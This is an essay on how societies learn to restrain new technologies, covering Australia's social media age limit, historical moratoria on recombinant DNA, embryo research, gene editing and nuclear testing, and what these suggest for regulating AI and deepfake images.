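Social media's first age limit came from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, which required websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13. Ed Markey, who sponsored it in the House, had wanted to protect children up to 16, but online businesses objected, and civil liberties groups worried that teenagers would lose access to information they needed. When social networks appeared a few years later, most found it simplest to exclude children under 13 and ask new users for a date of birth.

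A minimum age that began as a compromise about data became the usual answer to when a child is ready for social media, although nobody had chosen it for that purpose. Many younger children joined anyway. In a 2011 survey by danah boyd and colleagues, more than half of American parents of 12-year-olds said their child had a Facebook account, and most of those parents had helped create it. eSafety (2025), Australia's online safety regulator, found many services still relied on the age children gave when they signed up.

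Use grew much faster than rules did. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American teenagers who said they were online "almost constantly" rose from 24% in 2014–15 to 46% in 2022. An Australian government study found that 96% of children aged 10 to 15 used social media, according to *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026), an editorial in a medical journal.

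By then children's friendships depended on social media. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) asked American university students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok for four weeks. On average they wanted $59 to leave by themselves, but they would have paid $28 to have everyone at their university leave, themselves included. Many were using a product they wished didn't exist, because leaving by themselves would cut them off. Andreoni and colleagues' groups stayed with blue for the same reason, but in TikTok's case a company was also making money from people staying.

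Social media companies had strong reasons to keep young users and knew more than outsiders did about how the platforms affected them. Research leaked by Frances Haugen in 2021 found that 32% of teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse. But there were business interests on both sides. News Corp's Australian newspapers, which compete with the platforms for advertising and had argued with Meta over payment for news, campaigned in 2024 to raise the minimum age for social media to 16. Many parents joined the campaign for their own reasons, some after reading Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation*, which blames smartphones and social media for a rise in mental illness among the young.

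### The disputed evidence of harm

Some children have encountered abuse or dangerous material on social media, but researchers disagree about whether social media explains much of the general decline in teenagers' mental health.

A survey of 365 Australian adolescents just before the new age limit shows why this is hard to settle. In *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) found that those who had started using social media younger had more symptoms of anxiety and depression. But starting age accounted for only about 5% of the variation in anxiety and 3% in depression. Having an account had a weaker link with anxiety and no clear link with depression. Most of the adolescents came from well-off urban families.

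Small average differences can matter across a whole population, and they can hide large harms to a few children. But the differences may have a cause other than social media. The children answered all the questions at one time, so an anxious child may have turned to social media early, or a difficult home may have led to both the anxiety and the early use. In *Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media*, Lim, Cheng and Lim (2026) conclude that the evidence does not support a simple link between screen time and harm. In their review, the risk seems to depend more on how vulnerable a child is and what the child sees than on screen time.

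Better evidence of cause comes from Facebook's early years, when it opened to American colleges one group at a time. Luca Braghieri and colleagues compared students at colleges that got access earlier with students at colleges that got it later, and found in 2022 that Facebook's arrival had worsened students' mental health. This is fairly persuasive evidence about students in 2004–06, but weaker evidence about a 12-year-old watching short videos chosen by an algorithm, because the study covered only college students and Facebook had no such videos then. By the time researchers had this evidence, children were using newer kinds of social media.

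### Australia's minimum age

The Australian law requires platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts. It covers ten services, including YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat. Companies can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. Julie Inman Grant, who heads the regulator, eSafety, said in its *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* that the reform was "unwinding 20 years of entrenched social media practices."

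Mediaweek's *eSafety puts five social platforms on notice* (2026) reports that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025. Australia has only about two million people aged 10 to 15, but the figure doesn't establish near-total success, because a child can have many accounts and some of the closed ones may have been dormant.

eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) gives a better picture. It compares answers from the same 803 children aged 10 to 15, and from their parents, shortly before the law took effect and again in March and April 2026.

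| | Before | After about three months |
|---|---|---|
| Child has an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Child used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Child thinks "most kids my age use social media" | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parent feels pressure to allow what other parents allow | 22.6% | 17.3% |
| Parent unaware of a child's recent social media use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

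About seven in ten of the children who had an account before the law still had one, and few needed elaborate tricks to keep it. Half of those with an account said a platform hadn't asked them to confirm their age. Others had accounts that listed them as 16 or over, and 18% said the age check had got their age wrong.

Children used social media as often as before, and messaging services more often, while their use of AI chatbots did not change significantly. Their sleep, self-esteem and general wellbeing stayed the same. The wellbeing results are weak evidence against the theory behind the law, because the law hardly changed children's behaviour and so could not be expected to affect their wellbeing. The survey also had no comparison group, and the same children were a few months older the second time. Because older children are more likely to have accounts, the figures may understate the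 law's effect.

A smaller study had a similar result. Researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17, and over 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose among those over 16. The older group roughly indicates what might have happened without the law, so the law may have had a modest effect.

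The regulator, eSafety, had hoped the law would "create normative change," and children's beliefs about their peers' social media use did change more than their own use. Fewer children now thought that most people their age used social media, although most still used it. This belief could help a new norm take hold, since a child who thinks others have left has less reason to stay, but it could also fade once children learn how many of their peers still have accounts. eSafety suspects that public discussion, rather than lost accounts, caused the shift. Parents put the right age for social media at about 15 on average, and children put it at 13.6.

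Jaywalkers in Los Angeles in 1925 broke the new rule in front of a crowd, and the whistle drew attention to them. Public disapproval is harder to apply in Australia, where a child watching videos in a bedroom breaks no law and has no audience. If more parents also fail to notice, as the survey suggests, disapproval has less chance to hold the social norm in place.

Australia is relying on putting pressure on the companies. By March, eSafety (2026) was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Stanciuc's *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator* (2026) describes a bill, announced in June, that would double the maximum fine and let the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails. A Senate committee backed the bill in August. But MLex (2026) reported on 19 August that the regulator had not yet sought a penalty in court. Legal challenges to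 the law were due to be heard in November, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026).

So far, late learning about social media has reduced the number of children with accounts and made it easier for some parents to say no. It can do little for people who were ten in 2012 and had left school long before the law came in.

### Did these societies learn in the only way they could?

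There is a good case that both societies did roughly what they should have. Nobody in 1908 could have designed traffic lights, driving tests or crash standards for a nation of motorists, because people developed these by watching what went wrong. The early rules were bad. Indiana still had a city speed limit of ten miles an hour in 1919, and such limits were almost impossible to enforce. Speed limiters set at 25 miles an hour would have made cars much less useful, including to people who lived far from a doctor or a railway.

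Early rules for social media had similar faults. In 2006, when American politicians worried mainly about strangers approaching children on MySpace, the House of Representatives voted 410 to 15 to make schools and libraries that received certain federal funds restrict access to social networks. The bill did not pass the Senate. It would have done nothing about recommendation algorithms or endless feeds, which hardly existed then, and it would have most affected children who had no computer at home. The age limit of 13 also led many children to lie about their age.

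I find this explanation less persuasive for cars than for social media. By the 1930s, people had good evidence from use about the dangers of dashboards and steering columns, so ignorance cannot explain the wait until 1966. Manufacturers benefited from blaming drivers and pedestrians, and customers had little way to find out which cars would protect them in a crash. Researchers are still arguing about the basic facts of social media, partly because companies kept much of the best data to themselves.

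Learning from use also doesn't require everyone to use the same thing. If Cincinnati had adopted speed limiters, it could have counted child deaths for two years, compared them with those in a similar city, and repealed the rule if its drawbacks were too great. That would have been the kind of correctable decision Collingridge wanted. The rule might have been foolish, but it would have affected only one city.

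Australia is now running such a trial for other countries, several of which are preparing similar laws. Most of the children in the survey were already using social media when Australia's law took effect, so for them the trial tests whether a government can take it away, which is harder than delaying it. Parents of children aged 10 to 12 already report less pressure to go along with other families. Children who were six when the law took effect will turn 16 in 2035 and may be the first to show what growing up under it is like.

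## What happened when a technology was held back on purpose?

Australia is trying to take social media away from children who already use it. Scientists and governments have sometimes held a technology back earlier, before many people had it. These cases show whether doing so can gain time and what people do with that time.

| Technology | Who held it back | For how long | How the delay ended |
|---|---|---|---|
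| Recombinant DNA | American biologists, by open letter | July 1974 to February 1975 | Scientists voted to resume under strict rules |
| Growing human embryos past 14 days | The British Parliament | Since 1990 | Still in force |
| Editing genes that children inherit | Scientists' statements and national laws | Since 2015 | One scientist ignored it in 2018, but it mostly holds |
| Nuclear tests | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain | November 1958 to September 1961 | The Soviet Union resumed testing |

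### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In June 1971 the biologist Robert Pollack heard about the plan from one of Berg's students and telephoned Berg to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Berg consulted other scientists and postponed that part of the work a few months later.

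Other laboratories were soon moving genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, and in 1973 participants at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks. The Academy turned to Berg, who with Baltimore and other colleagues (1974) published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria or other viruses. Scientists were to wait until they understood the hazards better or had a way to stop the molecules from spreading. Berg and his colleagues acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk."

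The letter had no legal force, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The pause demanded little of scientists. Most genetic research could continue, and they could expect a short wait because the letter called for an international meeting early the next year. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for the vast majority of this research, so it had a way to enforce any rules that followed.

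Three working groups used the time to sort experiments by how dangerous they might be. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met for three and a half days at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, with 16 journalists who had agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. The most useful idea was "biological containment", which meant using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The British-based biologist Sydney Brenner led a session on it, and some participants stayed up that night designing a safer virus.

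On the third evening, lawyers explained who might sue the scientists if something went wrong and which government agencies might take over. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to agree. The next morning they voted overwhelmingly for Brenner's proposition that work should go ahead with safeguards and that "the pause is over." Only four or five people opposed the final statement, including James Watson, who had signed the letter asking for the pause.

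An NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules the next day, and full guidelines followed in July 1976. They set four levels of physical protection, from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks and showers, and three levels of biological containment. At the middle biological level, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the lab. In all, scientists stopped the riskiest work for about seven months and then worked under tight restrictions, which the authorities did not substantially relax until the end of 1978, according to Fredrickson.

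The delay gave scientists time to design precautions, but they could not learn how dangerous the work was because, as Fredrickson notes, they had put off the experiments that would have shown it. Thirty years later, Berg (2004) wrote in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that hundreds of millions of experiments had produced no documented harm to public health. Fredrickson argues that nobody should judge the 1975 decision by what scientists learned later, which is fair to the people who made it. But the case then shows only that scientists can stop when they are worried, not that stopping prevented a disaster.

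### What Asilomar left out

The biologist David Baltimore opened the Asilomar meeting by ruling out discussion of human genetic engineering and biological warfare. He thought the first would bring in ethical and political questions that could obscure the technical ones. Cobb (2025) recounts in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that Baltimore called recombinant DNA possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare but said the meeting was not designed to deal with that use. The Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme to use recombinant DNA in weapons.

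The organisers also had little contact with their critics. They considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but did not after he proposed discussing eugenics and who should control research. The activist group Science for the People sent a letter asking for the pause to continue until the public had a say. Participants received copies but never formally discussed it. The Issues in Science and Technology essay *CRISPR Democracy* quotes Senator Edward Kennedy's complaint that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

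The essay argues that scientists kept control over which risks counted by reducing the question to laboratory safety. The Asilomar meeting did not consider the effects of deliberately releasing engineered organisms. When companies began selling genetically modified crops two decades later, farmers and consumers in many countries fought over ecology, patents and corporate power, all of which the meeting had left aside.

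Berg argued in his defence that these possibilities were still far off, and that a three-day meeting had to concentrate on the experiments scientists were about to do. He expected society to deal with the rest as it became pressing. This answer is reasonable about crops but less convincing about weapons, since that danger already existed. It is also less convincing about money, because in November 1974, during the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on basic recombinant DNA methods on behalf of Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had both signed the letter asking others to wait. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety.

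Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976, and several teams raced to copy the gene for insulin. Early in 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. His team discovered the breach but kept studying the results before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory reported that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules." Genentech lawfully avoided the strictest rules by building its genes from chemicals instead of taking them from human cells. The scientists racing in 1977 belonged to the same small profession as those who had stopped work in 1974, but they were now competing for a valuable product.

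The public discussion that Asilomar had avoided took place anyway. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, imposed its own three-month moratorium and later extended it by three months, as The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* describes. The city appointed seven residents to advise it, including a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse. None had done biological research. Cambridge Day reports that they met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, like a jury. They unanimously recommended letting the research proceed under rules adapted from the NIH guidelines, and the council made those rules law in 1977.

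The half-year delay had some value even though the residents reached nearly the same conclusion as the scientists. They had not known in advance that they would agree, and people who distrusted the scientists had more reason to accept a decision from their neighbours. In one respect, Cambridge also used its delay better than the country used the national one. The city gave particular people the job of hearing the arguments and set them a task they could finish.

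### Human embryo research in Britain

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England in July 1978. IVF creates embryos outside the body, and doctors often produced more than a patient needed. Scientists wanted to study the spare embryos to improve fertility treatment and understand early development, and no British law covered this research. Some people thought it was no worse than other research on human tissue, while others thought it was close to killing a child.

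In 1982 the British government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its 16 members included doctors, lawyers, social workers and a theologian. Two years later the committee proposed that scientists should need a licence to study human embryos and should never keep one alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. At about that time a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, the embryo begins to form the layers from which organs develop, and it can no longer split into twins. Lancaster University's *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule?* explains that the limit marked a biological stage as well as a number of days.

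Biology did not settle the moral question, however. Someone who believes that an embryo has a right to life from fertilisation has no reason to accept day 14 as the limit, and three members of the committee opposed all research on embryos. The limit was a compromise that most people could accept. In an interview quoted by BioEdge, Warnock said the proposals got through Parliament only because they named a definite number of days, beyond which keeping an embryo alive would be a crime. A rule against research on "well-developed" embryos would have led to arguments in every laboratory about which embryos it covered.

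Parliament took six more years to pass the law. In 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill to ban embryo research altogether, but opponents used up the debating time and the bill failed. Medical organisations set up a voluntary licensing body that year, and scientists and patients began to campaign. A few days before the decisive vote in April 1990, doctors in London reported the first pregnancies from embryos they had tested for inherited disease. The Commons then voted 364 to 193 to allow research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made the 14-day limit law and created a regulator to issue licences.

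British society argued for twelve years between the first IVF birth and the Act, while the research continued. Experience during those years also helped change the vote, because members of Parliament could see what the work was for. Gaining time for moral learning does not always require stopping a technology completely. Parliament allowed the part that most people could accept and limited what came next.

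The limit was also easy to obey for its first 25 years. Embryos survived in the laboratory for at most five or six days, according to BioNews' *Should we extend the 14-day period for cultivating human embryos?*. In 2016, teams in Cambridge and New York grew human embryos for 12 to 13 days. Both ended their experiments before day 14 because of the rule, although in New York it was only a guideline. Their decisions to stop are better evidence of restraint than the previous 25 years of compliance.

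Scientists then began asking for a longer limit. Bristows' *Human embryo research* notes that new international guidelines for stem cell research called for public engagement about changing the rules in 2021. The British regulator recommended a 28-day limit in 2024. Its chief executive, Peter Thompson, said in BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* that studying this period could help explain problems in early pregnancy and the origins of congenital diseases. PoliticsHome's *We're reviewing the 14-day limit on human embryo research* says the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, is examining the rule "amid fears" that Britain will lose its lead.

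Warnock's committee reached its limit as a compromise and did not claim to have found a permanent moral boundary. A sceptic could say it was never much of a limit if people want to move it as soon as it gets in their way. But it made anyone who wants to go further persuade Parliament first, and supporters of a longer limit are still trying to do so ten years after researchers could first grow embryos to nearly day 14.

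### Children with edited genes

CRISPR, a gene-editing method developed in 2012, made it much easier to change an embryo's DNA. If the embryo becomes a person, that person's descendants can inherit the changes. In March 2015 a group that included Berg and Baltimore called for a worldwide moratorium on heritable changes to the human genome. That December, the organisers of an international summit in Washington said that laboratory research could continue, but that it would be irresponsible to make such changes in people until the method was safe enough and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate.

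The statement did not appoint anyone to decide when society agreed, and it carried no penalty for a breach. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to protect them from HIV, although there were already safe ways to do that. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison, according to BioNews' *From nuclear bombs to nuclear genomes*. The world learned about the births because He Jiankui wanted people to know. A pregnancy with an edited embryo looks like any other, so a more discreet doctor might have escaped notice.

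The norm against heritable gene editing survived He Jiankui's breach and may have grown stronger. He had expected admiration, and his punishment showed other scientists what they could expect if they did the same. Most countries prohibit heritable editing, and since 2015 the US Congress has repeatedly barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials of it.

Commercial interest returned in 2025. *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing* (Palmgren, 2025) describes two new American companies, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, that planned to explore editing embryos but had not said which diseases they would try to prevent. A third, Bootstrap Bio, had similar plans. According to WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil*, Preventive started with $30 million, and its backers include the heads of OpenAI and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

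Two of the three companies had closed by April 2026. They cited money problems and internal conflict, according to the Center for Genetics and Society, which opposes heritable editing, so the closures were not a victory for restraint. Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, told WIRED that she wanted to start another company and move faster.

Three scientific and industry associations had called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing in May 2025 (Foong 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*), and they repeated the call in November in response to the companies. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, also argue for waiting at least ten more years. They think the method's safety is unproven, its ethical and political problems are unsolved, and there is little medical need for it. Most couples who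 risk passing on a genetic disease can already have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one.

These are strong reasons to wait, but more than ten years have already passed since the first call. Scientists have since developed more precise ways of editing, while society has made much less progress toward broad agreement. Jasanoff warned early on that a moratorium "without provisions for ongoing public deliberation" bypasses democracy. In February 2025, 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference. They included activists, artists and members of Indigenous groups, but Cobb (2025) reports in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that they held no debate on human genetic engineering. Another ten years would bring new safety data, but probably not more agreement unless someone also takes responsibility for public discussion.

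### Nuclear tests

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Scientists soon found strontium-90, a radioactive product of such tests, in milk and in children's teeth. Protests grew in many countries. By early November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing, without a treaty.

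Diplomats used the pause in nuclear testing to negotiate a permanent ban. They could not agree on how many inspections each side should allow to check whether a tremor was an earthquake or a secret underground explosion. Weapons designers kept working, and the Los Alamos laboratory carried out small secret experiments that released almost no nuclear energy. France, which had not joined the pause, tested its first bomb in 1960. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing after nearly three years, and the United States followed two weeks later. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out more tests than in any other year.

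After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain avoided their dispute over inspections by banning only tests that other countries could detect from a distance. Their treaty of August 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but allowed them underground. Radioactive fallout declined sharply, although France and China continued to test in the atmosphere for years. But the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

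The treaty was a success for public health, and it is a partial exception to Marchant's view that nobody is likely to slow technologies with military value. It stopped the harm that parents had evidence of in their children's teeth, but it did much less to slow the arms race. It also moved the explosions out of sight, which removed one of the public's main reasons to object.

### The taboo on using nuclear weapons

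No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. At first, many military planners saw the bomb as a larger version of existing weapons, and President Eisenhower gave some commanders authority to use it in an emergency if they could not reach him. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?* explains that people later came to see nuclear weapons as a separate category and not using them as normal. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald called this the nuclear taboo.

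Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* that the usual explanation for this restraint, deterrence, is wrong or incomplete. Fear of retaliation cannot explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons against countries that had none, such as Iraq in 1991. She thinks American leaders increasingly felt such an attack would be wrong, or knew that others would condemn it.

An article in War on the Rocks defends the usual view, arguing that leaders refrained during the Cold War because they never saw a clear advantage in a nuclear strike, and that both superpowers worked hard to keep it that way. This fits the Cuban crisis well. It may also explain why the United States didn't use nuclear weapons in Iraq, where it could win with ordinary weapons and had much to lose from making nuclear war seem acceptable. Public opinion is another reason to doubt the taboo. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino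 found in 2017 that most Americans in a survey experiment would approve of a nuclear strike that killed two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers.

A third explanation is luck. Weiner (2023) discusses the argument of the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas that accidents and misunderstandings failed to start a nuclear war partly by chance. The record cannot rule this out. If the chance of nuclear use is p in any year, and one year does not affect another, then

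chance of n years without use = (1 − p)ⁿ

If the risk of nuclear war were 1% a year, the world would have had about a 44% chance of avoiding one for the 81 years since 1945. Even at 3% a year, the chance would have been about 8%. A long peace therefore does not prove that the restraint is reliable.

Each explanation may be right about different occasions. A moral norm may keep leaders from considering nuclear weapons in an ordinary war, fear of retaliation may hold them back in a crisis, and luck may decide what happens after a false alarm. Tannenwald herself accepts that luck played some part. If she is right about the norm, it developed after countries had built the weapons, while thousands stood ready for use. This is an encouraging example of late moral learning, but the world had to survive the years before the norm was strong.

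### Why some delays held

| | People who had to cooperate | Money at stake | Detecting a breach | Visible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A small profession, mostly with one funder | Little | Hard, but colleagues talked | None |
| Embryos past 14 days | Licensed laboratories in one country | Little | Fairly easy, by inspection | Disputed |
| Heritable editing | Scientists and clinics in many countries | Little so far | Hard | Might take years to appear |
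| Nuclear tests in the air | Three governments, then more | Little | Easy | Fallout |
| Nuclear tests underground | The same governments | Little | Hard at the time | Little |

With so few cases, a pattern across the table could easily be a coincidence. Comparisons within a single case are more informative because more of the circumstances stay the same. The governments that signed the 1963 treaty gave up tests that others could detect and kept those that others might miss. Tests in the air also did more visible harm, so the treaty's terms don't show whether detection or harm mattered more, but the record of the negotiations shows that detection played a large part. In recombinant DNA research, the scientists and their techniques changed little between 1974 and 1977, but the scientists' respect for the rules declined as the possible profits grew.

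The number of people involved matters mainly because a larger group is more likely to include someone reckless enough to break the restriction. Thousands of scientists observed the moratorium on heritable editing, but one broke it. When a single breach can do great harm, it is not enough for nearly everyone to cooperate.

People held back most reliably when they had little to give up. This may be the most important condition, but the table leaves it out. In 1990, nobody could grow an embryo for 14 days. Couples at risk of passing on a disease had alternatives to gene editing. The nuclear powers had already tested hydrogen bombs when they stopped testing in 1958, and the biologists of 1974 expected to wait only until a meeting the following year.

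### Which of these conditions hold for AI

Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and they need enormous numbers of specialised chips. This makes agreement easier than it would be among thousands of clinics. But other developers are following them, and once a company releases a model for download, it cannot recall the copies. An agreement among today's leaders would have to expand to include these developers, whereas the agreement on nuclear tests failed to expand when France began testing.

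Commercial conditions are much less favorable to restraint in AI than in any of the four cases. The South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) doubts that anyone could repeat the 1975 meeting even in biology, because so many researchers now have money at stake and no longer discuss their work openly. In 2004, Berg thought that the Asilomar model would fail on questions involving economic self-interest or deep conflicts of values, and AI involves both. Cobb goes further and writes that once large financial interests are involved, as they now are in AI, it is "already too late to do much to restrict development."

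Cobb's conclusion seems too strong. Anthropic has held advanced models back from general release even though it stood to lose a great deal of money. Governments have also imposed costly rules on profitable industries, as the US Congress did with cars in 1966. Still, the history gives a reason to expect that voluntary restraint in AI will be fragile and will need enforcement sooner than restraint on recombinant DNA did.

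Outsiders can easily see when a company releases a model to the public, and they can get some idea of a large training project from its data centres and electricity use, but they cannot easily see what the company does with a model internally. If governments followed the pattern of 1963, they would restrict releases and perhaps the largest training projects, and leave companies' internal research alone. The public would then see fewer new products and might conclude that AI had slowed down, even though companies were still privately improving the models that could change the field fastest.

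Some harms from AI are easier to see than others. When AI agents break into another company's computers, the victim may notice within weeks and can identify the cause. If chatbots gradually make teenagers worse at friendship, parents may notice only after years, and researchers may still be arguing about the cause. Judging by the nuclear case, people will find it easier to win restraints on AI break-ins than on chatbots that harm teenagers' friendships.

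Lawmakers could follow the example of the 14-day rule for embryo research and limit AI capabilities that no system yet has. A limit set now would cost businesses little, because none depend on those capabilities, and it would force a debate before anyone crossed it. But embryos develop through known stages on a known schedule, whereas AI researchers have misjudged the arrival of some capabilities by decades. Lawmakers would also need a measure of what an AI model can do that is as easy to check as a number of days, and nobody has found one.

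### The cases nobody remembers

Writers on technology return to Asilomar and the test ban because people there did hold something back, while failed attempts get less attention. In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years, when most of the countries that signed had no useful way of bombing from the air. At the 1907 conference, France, Germany and Russia were among the countries that declined to renew the agreement, and within a decade European armies were bombing cities. The 1899 conference also banned shells designed to spread poison gas, which both sides used in the First World War.

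Biology also had a failure of restraint around the time of the Asilomar meeting. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, note that the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between states, came into force on 26 March 1975. The Soviet Union was a party to it but continued its secret weapons programme. The convention had no inspection system. Cobb reports that members of the friendly Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in the weapons work.

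The famous cases of holding back a technology can show that restraint is possible and suggest what helps it, but they cannot show how likely it is to work for AI. Nobody has a complete list of attempts, so the real success rate is unknown. If people had tried to hold back twenty technologies and succeeded with four, a history of those four would make restraint look normal even though sixteen attempts had failed.

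The bias could also go in the opposite direction, because a delay that works early enough may leave little to write about. Dozens of leading researchers have warned against creating "mirror life", microbes built from molecules that are mirror images of natural ones, because people and animals might have no defence against them. Nobody has yet made such an organism. If nobody ever does, historians may find it hard to tell whether the warning stopped researchers or the work was too difficult.

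## Which norms about AI have formed so far, and how quickly?

People have agreed on some rules about AI within weeks, mostly where AI offered a new way to do something they already thought was wrong. After several years, they still don't agree on questions that AI raised for the first time, such as whether a child should have a chatbot for a friend.

The table dates four events in three areas. It splits research in two because journals made rules about AI before AI could do serious mathematics. A shared rule is one adopted by several organisations or much of a profession. An enforced rule is one written with AI in mind that lets someone punish a breach, for example by imposing a fine or retracting a paper. Months are counted from when the technology first became available to the public.

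| | Wide availability | Organised objection | Shared rule | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real people | January 2018 | Already under way | February 2018 (1 month) | July 2019 (18 months) |
| AI in journal articles | November 2022 | January 2023 (2 months) | February 2023 (3 months) | September 2023 (10 months) |
| AI in mathematical research | August 2025 | September 2025 (1 month) | June 2026 (10 months) | Due by the end of 2026 (16 months) |
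| AI companions for young people | September 2022 | February 2023 (5 months) | None on the main question | November 2025 (38 months) |

The starting dates are judgements, and choosing different ones can change the gaps considerably. The last row starts when Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, opened to the public. Starting instead in November 2017, when the earlier companion app Replika opened, makes the gap before the first enforced rule eight years rather than three.

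### Sexual images made with AI

In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos in which he had swapped the performers' faces for those of famous actresses. From January 2018, a free program called FakeApp let other people make their own. By mid-February, Reddit, Twitter and Pornhub had banned such videos.

The websites could act quickly because people had already argued over most of the issues. Since 2012, campaigners, including women whose former partners had posted private photographs of them, had been pressing American states to outlaw publishing intimate images without consent. Most states had passed such laws before FakeApp appeared.

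Legislators took much longer to extend these laws to fakes. Virginia did so in July 2019 and other states followed one by one, but the federal Take It Down Act became law only in May 2025, more than seven years after FakeApp. The act makes it a crime to publish such images, real or fake, and since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

The EU went further and banned the tools. Early in 2026 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made sexualised images of real people without their consent. The ban followed worldwide outrage over the images, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). Members of the European Parliament proposed it that March (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*), adding it to a package meant mainly to simplify the EU's AI rules and postpone some of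 them. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026), almost nine years after FakeApp appeared.

Most of those years passed before anyone in Brussels or Washington started work on these laws. US senators introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024, and it became law eleven months later. The EU ban took effect about nine months after MEPs proposed it. Each law followed an incident that politicians could not easily ignore. In the United States, a boy in Texas had used an app in October 2023 to make fake nudes of girls at his school.

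Slow moral learning cannot explain a delay like this, because the main websites had condemned the practice within about a month. A society can recognise a wrong long before it gives the victims an effective remedy, as with industrial injury in Ogburn's history.

Meanwhile the technology became much easier to use. FakeApp needed hundreds of pictures of the victim, a powerful graphics card and hours of processing. By 2019 an app called DeepNude could make a fake nude from one photograph of a clothed woman. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 "nudify" websites, which had received 200 million visits in six months. By 2026 a user could ask a chatbot built into a social network for such an image.

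These changes affected who needed to obey the rule. A law against publishing fakes may deter an adult who spends an evening making one, but is less likely to deter a 14-year-old who can make one between lessons. The EU ban puts more of the burden on companies. It covers AI systems sold for this purpose and those sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent it (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps*, 2026), so it can apply to general chatbots as well as specialised apps. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). It is too early to know how strictly regulators will enforce the ban.

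### Credit and disclosure in research

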